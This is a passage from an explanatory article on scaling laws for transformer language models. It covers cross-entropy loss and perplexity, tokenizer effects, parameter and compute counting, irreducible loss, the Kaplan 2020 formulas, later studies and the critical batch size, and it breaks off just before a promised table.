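# How validation perplexity falls with model size and training steps in transformer language models

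## What perplexity, parameter count and training steps measure

Validation perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it did not see during training, and lower is better. In transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, perplexity falls regularly as the model gains parameters (its adjustable numbers) and as training goes on. Researchers can therefore fit formulas, known as scaling laws, to the results of small training runs and use them to predict the results of much larger ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and published an influential early set of these formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

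Perplexity became a subject of public debate in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published figures for the company's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own curve. Reading either curve, or any scaling law, requires knowing what each axis measures.

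### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their text averaged 4.3 characters per token and 1.4 tokens per word.

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct answer is the token that did come next in the text, so no one has to label the data. The parameters start at random values. After each set of predictions, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the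 error, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. A passage of 1,024 tokens, the usual length in the 2020 study, provides about 1,024 predictions to learn from at once.

This stage is pretraining, and its product is a base model. Perplexity figures normally describe base models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. (This is the same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

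A large enough model can partly memorise its training text, which makes its score on that text a poor measure of how it will handle anything new. Researchers therefore keep back a validation set, which some papers call a test set. Kaplan and colleagues held out 0.66 billion of their 22.9 billion tokens, about 3 per cent. The validation score is reliable only if the held-out passages do not also appear in the training data, which is hard to guarantee with text from the public web. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from scoring 13 base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes. The sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges and the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

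### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

The calculation begins with the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

The result is the cross-entropy loss, L, or log-perplexity. Its unit is the nat per token. Perplexity is e raised to the power L.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the procedure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

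| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, so the loss is 10.13 / 4 = 2.53 nats per token and the perplexity is e^2.53, about 12.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. Giving the correct token a very low probability raises this average sharply. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the perplexity would have been 22.4.

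A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 20.1, a loss of 2.5 to 12.2, and a loss of 2.0 to 7.4. Each fall of half a nat divides perplexity by 1.65, and a fall of 0.01 nats lowers it by about 1 per cent from any starting value. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Some researchers use logarithms to base 2 and report loss in bits, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the loss in bits gives the same perplexity.

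Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs differing only in their random starting point end up roughly 0.02 nats apart in loss, or 2 per cent in perplexity. One cannot tell which of two recipes is better from a single pair of runs that differ by less than that.

### Tokenizers, texts and bits per byte

The loss is averaged per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a model gives these pieces probabilities of 0.025 and 0.8. Their product is 0.02, the same probability the first model gave the whole word, so the two models find the sentence equally likely. But the total loss of 10.13 nats is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the average loss drops to 2.03 and the perplexity to 7.6, even though the second model predicts the sentence no better. In *Perplexity of a probability distribution*,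 Lambert warns against comparisons across vocabularies for this reason.

Compression suggests the repair. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the link: a token with probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits to encode for someone who has the same model, and practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the total for a long text. The chocolate sentence costs 14.6 bits under either tokenizer. It is 23 characters long, and a plain English character takes up one byte, so both models score 14.6 / 23 = 0.64 bits per byte. In general:

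bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

At 4.3 characters per token, a loss of 2.5 nats per token is about 0.84 bits per character. A model whose tokenizer produced 3 characters per token would need a loss of 1.74 nats, or a perplexity of 5.7, to perform equally well. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas account for this by allowing a change of tokenizer to multiply every loss by a constant. They note that the constants that set the height of their curves therefore have no fundamental meaning.

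The 2026 figures may have this problem. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published series may not correct for the change. If it does not, part of the difference between the two models' figures comes from the change in units.

Bits per byte does not correct for differences between texts, such as the repeated names and fixed syntax that make program code more predictable than conversation. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, object that evaluations commonly report a single perplexity on one held-out mixture, although any such mixture contains many domains with their own distributions of language. Their benchmark measures the fit to 546 domains instead. Perplexity also depends on context length, since a transformer predicts better when it has more preceding text.

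机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists a loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These values cannot be compared directly because each company measured loss on its own data in its own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

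### Counting parameters

The parameter count, N, is the number of adjustable weights in the model. Nearly all of them sit in the large matrices inside the layers, so two dimensions are enough for a good estimate: the number of layers, and the width, meaning how many numbers represent each token as it passes through. In the standard design the attention step of a layer uses four matrices of width × width. The feed-forward step uses two more, each four times that size. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared:

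N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The largest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The formula gives 12 × 48 × 1,600², or about 1.47 billion parameters. It leaves out small items such as biases.

The parameter count also leaves out the embeddings. The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the models in the 2020 study had a further row for each position in the context. With 50,257 tokens, 1,024 positions and a width of 1,600, the embeddings come to 82 million parameters, about 5 per cent of the full total. In a small model, the embeddings can hold most of the parameters. One of the smallest models that Kaplan and colleagues plotted had 2 layers and a width of 128, which gives 0.39 million parameters in the layers and 6.6 million in the embeddings. Its size is therefore about 0.4 million parameters without the embeddings and 7 million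 with them.

Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their parameter counts because the results looked cleaner. When they plotted loss against all parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves. When they plotted it against non-embedding parameters, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions. A single number can therefore represent a model's size.

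Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, recommend counting all parameters, including embeddings. By their estimate, the embeddings and the rest of the model are equal in size at around 10 million non-embedding parameters, and above a few hundred million the choice hardly matters. Below that, it changes the shape of the curves enough to explain much of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws over how to divide computing power between model size and data. Excluding embeddings gives a tidier plot, which is a reasonable argument for doing so, but Pearce and Song have the better case when the aim is to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

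### Steps, tokens and compute

In each training step, the program runs one batch of text through the model and updates every parameter once. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per step. Their standard run lasted 250,000 steps, so the model processed about 131 billion tokens.

The dataset Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 held only 22.9 billion tokens, so their standard run made nearly six full passes, or epochs, over the same text. The symbol D is ambiguous because Kaplan and colleagues use it for the size of the dataset, while Pearce and Song use it for the number of tokens the model processes in training. The two are equal when a run makes exactly one pass.

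A step count is hard to interpret without the batch size. Pearce and Song trained some tiny models for 4,000 steps of 65,536 tokens each, which is as much text as 500 steps at the batch size used in 2020. Doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps keeps the token count the same but may change the loss.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, and a short derivation links it to the other quantities. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much: 2 operations per parameter to carry the error signal back through the layers, and 2 to find the adjustment for the parameter itself. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters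 that processes D tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the batch size times the number of steps. The standard run with the 1.47-billion-parameter model would take 6 × 1.47 billion × 131 billion operations, or about 1.2 × 10²¹. Kaplan and colleagues quote compute in petaflop-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. On that scale the run comes to a little over 13.

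The formula leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with context length. For a width of 1,600 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the omitted computation is about 5 per cent of what the formula counts. By the same calculation, it would equal the formula's total at a context of 19,200 tokens.

For a fixed amount of compute, doubling the parameter count N halves the number of tokens D the model can be trained on.

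### Power laws and the irreducible loss

Most scaling laws are power laws, relations of the form y = a × x^b. Multiplying x by a given factor multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b × log x, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope b on a chart where both axes are logarithmic, with 1, 10 and 100 equally spaced. With a slope of −0.076, the value that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size, doubling x lowers the loss by 5 per cent and each tenfold increase lowers it by a further 16 per cent of its current value.

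These laws describe the loss. Perplexity is exponential in the loss, so a straight line on a plot of loss becomes a curve on a plot of perplexity.

No such line can continue forever, because the loss would eventually approach zero, and text is not perfectly predictable. Even an ideal predictor could not know which name a novelist will pick for a character. The irreducible loss, E, is the loss that remains however large the model is and however long it trains. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a string of random tokens attached to every passage. The tokens would raise the average loss by a constant that no model could remove, so progress would show only in how far the loss is above its minimum.

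Adding the floor E to the formula gives L = E + a × x^(−b). On logarithmic axes, L − E follows a straight line, but the loss L flattens as it nears E. The table compares two invented curves that start at the same loss. One is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.076. The other has a floor of 1.7 nats and an exponent of 0.2 for the part above the floor.

| Increase in scale | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.7 |
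|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 2.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.91 |

The two curves are nearly identical over the first factor of ten, although one exponent is more than twice the other. By a factor of 10,000 they are 0.4 nats apart. A fit over a narrow range can therefore look excellent and still extrapolate badly, and an exponent from a formula with a floor is a different quantity from one without. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute, with no floor. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind implies 0.178 for the loss above its floor. Pearce and Song attribute the gap partly to the missing floor term in Kaplan's formula, along with that study's smaller models and its exclusion of embedding parameters.

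E cannot be measured directly, so it is estimated from the fit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, but they conjectured a floor of around 1.7 nats per token from the point where two of their formulas conflict, and they called the numbers highly uncertain. The Chinchilla fit gave 1.69, and a re-analysis of the same data by the research group Epoch AI gave 1.82. Each floor applies only to a particular body of text and tokenizer. The near match between 1.7 and 1.69 is weak evidence that the estimates agree, because the studies used different texts and different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 50,257 and 32,000. OpenAI's loss of 0.761 on its own code is far below all three estimates but does not contradict them.

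## How validation loss falls as models gain parameters

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls by about 16 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters, but only if the model has enough text and trains for long enough. Earlier work on other kinds of neural network had suggested a similar pattern, and researchers have since tested it on several families of models.

### Evidence before 2020

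In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as the training data grows. Their experiments covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and used roughly 50 years of GPU time. For word-level language modelling, they trained networks of many sizes on portions of a billion-word corpus, from 0.1 to 40 per cent of it, and for each portion kept the network with the lowest loss on a fixed validation set. The networks were LSTMs and a related design. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory.

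The validation loss scaled as D^(−0.066), where D is the amount of data, so ten times the data lowered the loss by 14 per cent. The best model size, N parameters, grew as D^0.69. Together these results imply that the loss falls as N^(−0.095) when D grows as N^1.45. Ten times the parameters would therefore lower the loss by 20 per cent if the data also increased 28-fold.

A model of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more data. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A curve of loss against model size, such as the one Kaplan's group later drew, shows how much lower the loss levels off as the model grows.

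Design changes shifted the curves up or down but barely affected their slopes. Going from two to four layers made the LSTMs about 1.5 per cent worse, and a different optimizer (the method for updating the parameters) made the character-level models about 5 per cent better. Statistical theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the slopes they measured were so much shallower.

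The evidence for an exact power law was weaker than the straight lines make it look. *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a 2021 review, considers power laws no more than a good candidate for deep networks, because the studies offered no statistical tests or rival formulas. The review also notes how much tuning the lines required. When the larger language models in the Baidu study drifted above the line, the researchers blamed poor settings and retuned the models, which brought most of the points back. Some of the good fit therefore comes from using the line to choose which runs to retune.

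The first very large transformers came two years later. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* (2019) describes models of 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, all of the GPT-2 type and all trained on the same 174 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, news sites, stories and other web pages. The larger models had lower validation perplexities, and the largest reached 9.27. NVIDIA also tested them on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing its test articles from the training text. There the 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.68 and the 8.3-billion-parameter model 10.81, against a previous record of 16.43. (The WikiText figures are perplexities per word, so they are not comparable with the 9.27.)

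The project's main purpose was to show how to split one model across many processors. Its three model sizes are too few to establish a curve, and the largest model was still improving when its training stopped.

### The 2020 experiment

Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss falls as models gain parameters. Their dataset, WebText2, contained 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, a rough sign that people found the page interesting. On this text they trained models ranging from 768 non-embedding parameters, the number in a single layer of width 8, to 1.5 billion, about two million times as many.

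The aim was to bring each model close to its converged loss, which is the loss that a model of its size would approach with unlimited data and steps. That keeps the other two limits, data and training time, out of the comparison. Only the very largest models showed any possible sign of overfitting, meaning that they had begun to learn peculiarities of the training text that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues left the smallest one-layer models out of the fit, as well as the largest models, which had not fully converged. Including them changed the fitted numbers only marginally. The result was

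L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N excludes embeddings. The large constant is the model size at which the formula would give a loss of exactly 1 nat.

For a model with 100 million parameters, the ratio in the brackets is 880,000. Its natural logarithm is 13.69, and 0.076 times that is 1.04. The loss is e^1.04, or 2.83 nats per token, and the perplexity is e^2.83, or 16.9. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

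| Non-embedding parameters | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | 29.1 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 16.9 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 10 billion (extrapolation) | 1.99 | 7.3 |

Each loss is 0.84 times the one above it. The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers perplexity by about 12, the next by about 6 and the last by between 3 and 4. The percentage reduction in perplexity also shrinks, from 42 per cent for the first increase to 32 per cent for the last. To halve the loss from any starting point, a model would need about 9,000 times as many parameters.

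The model in the last row is nearly seven times larger than any in the study. The formula lets loss fall toward zero as models grow, so it must stop holding at some size. It reaches 1.7 nats at about 80 billion parameters, and Kaplan's group tentatively put the irreducible loss at that level. The group also tried a logarithmic curve and judged by eye that it fit the points less well than the power law.

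NVIDIA's two WikiText scores allow a rough check of the trend beyond 1.5 billion parameters. If the exponent of 0.076 still applies, going from 2.5 to 8.3 billion parameters should lower the loss by 9 per cent. Perplexities of 12.68 and 10.81 correspond to losses of 2.54 and 2.38 nats per word, a fall of 6 per cent. Measuring loss per word instead of per token does not affect these percentages. Two points are too few to show whether the shortfall arose because the curve was already flattening or because the larger model had not finished training.

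### Depth, width and attention heads

Two models with the same number of parameters can have very different proportions, such as many narrow layers in one and a few wide layers in the other. They can also differ in the size of the feed-forward step and the number of attention heads, which work in parallel to draw information from earlier tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time while holding N fixed. When they added layers, for example, they made every layer narrower to compensate. The loss varied by only a few per cent over a wide range of shapes. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of the largest GPT-2 design, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

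The differences in loss due to shape are small compared with the effect of a millionfold change in size, but they matter more to someone building a single model. By the formula for L(N), lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 1.5 times as many parameters, so a poorly shaped model can do no better than a well-shaped one with a third fewer parameters.

More recent measurements also show where the insensitivity ends. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the test loss of models that all have 20 million parameters:

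| Layers | Width | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,276 | 1.317 |
| 2 | 916 | 1.166 |
| 4 | 640 | 1.114 |
| 8 | 448 | 1.088 |
| 20 | 296 | 1.076 |
| 32 | 232 | 1.077 |

The loss changes by about 1 per cent between 8 and 32 layers, but it falls by 11 per cent between one layer and two. If Kaplan's exponent applied to these models, the same fall from size alone would take about five times the parameters. A likely reason is that a one-layer model gathers information from earlier tokens only once, while a second layer can use that information to select what to gather next. This supports leaving one-layer models out of the 2020 fit.

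A model's shape can also affect the conclusions researchers draw from a fitted curve. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues note in *Gemstones* that most scaling laws come from models with a narrow range of shapes and settings. They released more than 4,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training) from transformers of many shapes with up to 2 billion parameters, and stress how much these choices alter the resulting advice on how to build a model. Because the slope of the fitted line is only 0.076, a difference of a few per cent in loss is enough to change it noticeably.

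Depth appeared to matter much more when the parameter count included embeddings, which Kaplan and colleagues took as a sign that the embedding table could be smaller without harming performance. They also tried recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters several times to each token. These had slightly lower loss than standard transformers with the same parameter count, but slightly higher loss for the same amount of computation. Parameter count is therefore a good measure of size partly because a standard transformer uses each parameter once per token.

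### LSTMs and other architectures

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text as transformers of equal size, with the same context length of 1,024 tokens, and compared their loss at each position in the context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning as well as the transformers did, but they predicted later tokens less well. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can refer back to any earlier token directly, so the transformer makes better use of a long context.

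The transformers' loss fell roughly as a power law with a token's position in the passage, and it fell faster in larger models. Larger models also did better at every position except the first, where there is no preceding text to use. But even modest models trained on passages of only 8 tokens beat the largest standard models on the earliest tokens, because all their capacity could be used for those tokens. Averaging the loss over 1,024 positions therefore hides some differences in what models of the same size have learned.

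Later alternatives to the transformer have come closer to matching it. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) compared LLaMA, Meta's transformer design, with three designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Standard attention's computation grows with the square of the length, because it compares every token with every earlier one. The researchers trained each design at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese.

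Validation perplexity fell as model size increased in all four designs, on both test sets. Fitting training loss against compute gave exponents between 0.075 and 0.080, which agrees with Baidu's earlier finding that architecture has little effect on the slope. HGRN2, one of the new designs and a recurrent network like the LSTM, had the lowest perplexity at most sizes.

The linear designs still differed from LLaMA in two ways. The ratio of width to depth affected their results, so the 2020 finding about shape does not extend to every architecture. They were also worse at retrieving a particular passage from a long text. In the easier version of that test, LLaMA succeeded about half the time and the best linear model about 30 per cent of the time. The LSTMs had a similar weakness with long contexts, but in the linear models it hardly showed in the perplexity.

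### Text of other kinds

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models also improve on collections of text they weren't trained on. They scored models trained on WebText2 on two collections of books, on English Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web. The loss on each fell almost in parallel with the loss on WebText2, with nearly the same exponent.

A model's performance on the other collections depended almost entirely on its WebText2 loss. A large model partway through training did about as well on them as a smaller, fully trained model with the same WebText2 loss. Depth also made no difference in a comparison of models with about 1.5 billion parameters. The only exception was a 12-layer model that overfitted one of the book collections.

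The two losses fall almost in parallel but slowly diverge. If their exponents were equal, the gap between them would shrink by 16 per cent with every tenfold increase in model size. The measured gap instead grew very slowly, so the loss on the other text must have fallen at a slightly lower percentage rate. Even a difference of 0.005 between the exponents would shift the ratio between the losses by 7 per cent when the model grows a millionfold.

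A single validation curve cannot show whether a larger model narrows or widens the gap in loss between two kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) measures the change by fitting a power law to the relative loss on the two, which separates the initial gap from the difference in how fast each loss falls. The work includes 255 openly released transformers and compares, among other things, regional varieties of English.

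### Later families of models

Delphi, an open family of models from 2026, extends the test to much larger sizes. The models share one training recipe and one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, according to Marin Community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and recorded a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. The largest model has 25 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the largest in the 2020 study, and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, which required 300 times less compute than the training run.

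The loss kept falling predictably, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on the formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the average loss on the Paloma benchmark for the seven largest Delphi runs. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, or about 2 per cent in perplexity. A standard Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from model size and data, missed by 0.149 nats, or about 16 per cent, after a fit to the 81 smaller runs.

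Delphi's models differ in how much text they processed as well as in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model on the card trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Kaplan's L(N) does not apply to such a model, because the shortage of text would limit how far its loss could fall long before its size did.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, trained models at Meta with a fixed number of tokens per parameter. In their formula, the loss above a floor falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.091. Their fits explain more than 99.7 per cent of the variation in loss. Because tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so the exponent against model size is about 0.18, more than twice Kaplan's 0.076. Much of the difference can come from the floor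 and from the extra data that each larger model received, so it does not show that these models gained more from size alone.

*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of size. It covers 117 models trained on code, with many model sizes at each of several amounts of data. For every amount of data, validation loss fell steadily as parameter count grew, and the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

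## How larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps

When two models train on the same text with the same batch size, the larger one normally reaches any given loss in fewer steps, and therefore on fewer tokens, although each step takes more computation. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula to this pattern that gives the loss from the model size and the number of steps. They first had to adjust for batch size, because a step on a million tokens improves a model more than a step on a thousand.

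### What a training step is worth

At each step, the training program estimates the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss would change with each parameter. Computing the gradient exactly would require processing all the available text, so the program averages over one batch instead. The resulting estimate is right on average but noisy. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) calculates how much this noise slows progress.

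Their argument treats the loss near the current parameters as a simple curved surface. With an exact gradient, there is a best distance to move: far enough to benefit from the slope, but not so far that the surface curves back up. Noise makes part of each move random. The random part brings no benefit on average, but because of the curvature it still raises the loss, so the best distance is shorter. A larger batch reduces the noise, since the variance of an average over B examples is 1/B times the variance of a single example. The best expected fall in loss from one step works out as

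fall in loss = maximum fall / (1 + B_noise / B)

where the maximum fall is what an exact gradient would achieve. B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest version, it is the total variance of the gradient from one example to another, divided by the squared length of the exact gradient.

Doubling the batch doubles the computation per step. This raises a step's progress from 9 to 17 per cent of the maximum when the original batch is one tenth of the noise scale, but only from 91 to 95 per cent when it is ten times the noise scale.

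The noise scale usually grows during training because the exact gradient shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, while the variation between examples stays roughly the same. Large batches are therefore more useful late in a run than at the start.

### The critical batch size

Adding up the progress over a whole run gives a trade-off between steps and tokens. For a chosen target loss, let S_min be the fewest steps that could reach it, using enormous batches, and D_min the fewest tokens, using very small ones. A run that takes S steps and processes D tokens then satisfies

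(S / S_min − 1) × (D / D_min − 1) = 1

(McCandlish and colleagues write E, for examples, in place of D. Here E already stands for the irreducible loss.) The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min / S_min. Since D is the batch size times the number of steps, the relation is equivalent to two simpler ones:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. At a tenth of that size, it takes 11 times the minimum steps but only 1.1 times the minimum tokens.

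McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and computer games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for an agent playing the game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten. Their language models were LSTMs of several sizes, which had about the same noise scale at equal loss. Larger LSTMs ended with a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

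Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers of two sizes. They measured the critical batch size directly, by training with many different batch sizes, and fitted it with

B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21)

in tokens. At a loss of 3.0 nats this gives about 1.1 million tokens, and at 2.5 nats about 2.5 million. It doubles each time the loss falls by 13 per cent. The group's standard batch of 524,288 tokens was about half the critical size for a loss of 3.0, so reaching that loss took about three times the minimum steps and one and a half times the minimum tokens. Kaplan's group had little confidence in the formula far outside the losses they had measured.

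### Later measurements of the critical batch size

Loss falls as a model trains on more tokens, so a critical batch size that grows as the loss falls also grows with the number of tokens. A single run is not enough to tell which of the two it depends on. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated them using transformers of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They counted the steps each model needed to reach a target validation loss at a range of batch sizes.

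When the tokens grew in proportion to the parameter count N, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47, a 3.5-fold increase over the study's 14-fold range of model sizes. When every model was trained on the same 3 billion tokens, it grew only as N^0.087, an increase of about a quarter. The small increase at fixed tokens is evidence against the critical batch size depending on loss alone. A much larger model reaches a lower loss on the same tokens, and by Kaplan's formula even a 10 per cent lower loss should raise the critical batch size by 65 per cent.

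Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the critical batch size stops changing as networks get wider. If the starting values and learning rates (which set the size of each update) scale suitably with width, the training curve at each batch size approaches a limit. The critical batch size depends on these curves, so it must level off too.

The two groups also define the critical batch size differently. Zhang's group sets it where training requires 20 per cent more tokens than it would with a small batch, while Kaplan's group allowed 100 per cent more. On the trade-off curve above, a batch that requires 20 per cent more tokens is a fifth of Kaplan's critical size, so their figures would differ about fivefold even for identical models.

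In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different dataset, architecture and training method. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens were needed to reach a target loss. Their critical batch size grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.46, close to the 0.47 that Zhang's group had found for a single model size. When they plotted critical batch size against loss, each model size followed its own line. A single line may have seemed sufficient to Kaplan's group because they compared only two model sizes.

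To compare runs of very different lengths fairly, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets batch size with the token law from Zhang's group, B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47, where B_crit is the critical batch size in tokens and D is the number of training tokens. It subtracts 20 per cent from the result for safety and rounds down to a power of two. For 1 billion training tokens, the formula gives 0.39 million tokens per batch, or 262,144 after the reduction and rounding. For 152 billion, it gives 4.1 million, or 2,097,152 after the same steps.

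In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They used checkpoints from the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. From each checkpoint, they trained several short continuations with different batch sizes, each on 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 nats of the loss at smaller sizes. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for both model sizes.

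The gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude in these models, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point to its assumptions that training uses plain gradient descent and that the loss curves equally in all directions. Transformers normally train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update for each parameter, and their loss surfaces are far from evenly curved. The noise scale is still a good explanation of why large batches bring diminishing returns, but it is a poor way to choose a batch size for a modern model.

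The same team then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences and later to 4,096 as the critical size grew. After a final stage in which the learning rate fell to zero, its training loss was 2.543. This took 43 per cent fewer steps than a run with 1,024 sequences throughout, which ended at 2.549. A third run used 4,096 sequences from the start, took 75 per cent fewer steps than the 1,024-sequence run and ended at 2.551. With one run of each kind and differences below 0.01 nats, the ranking of the three means little. The more useful result is that the fourfold cut in steps raised the loss by only 0.002 nats.

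Very small batches can also raise the loss, which the trade-off formula does not allow for. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed 12 billion tokens at several batch sizes, adjusting the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) for each. The loss was 2.579 with 63 sequences per batch, 2.563 with 252, 2.637 with 2,016 and 2.891 with 8,064. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a modified law in which the best batch can be larger than one sequence.

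### A formula for loss from size and steps

With the batch size accounted for, Kaplan and colleagues could compare training curves by their minimum steps, S_min. They fitted

L(N, S_min) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76

The first term is the converged loss for a model with N non-embedding parameters. Its constants differ slightly from those of L(N) because this fit uses whole training curves. The second term is the loss that further training can still remove, and it depends only on the number of steps. The formula therefore gives every model a loss curve of the same shape but with a different final loss.

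A larger model reaches a given loss in fewer steps because that loss is further above its converged loss. For 100 million parameters, the first term, which is the converged loss, is 2.80. To reach a loss of 3.0, the second term must fall to 0.197, which takes 2,100 / 0.197^(1/0.76), or about 17,800 minimum steps. For 1 billion parameters, the first term is 2.35, so the second term only has to fall to 0.653, which takes about 3,700 minimum steps.

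The critical batch size at this loss is 1.07 million tokens, so training with batches of 524,288 tokens takes 1 + 1.07 million / 524,288 = 3.04 times the minimum number of steps. The table adds two more model sizes and lists the tokens and the compute, with compute estimated as C ≈ 6 × N × D.

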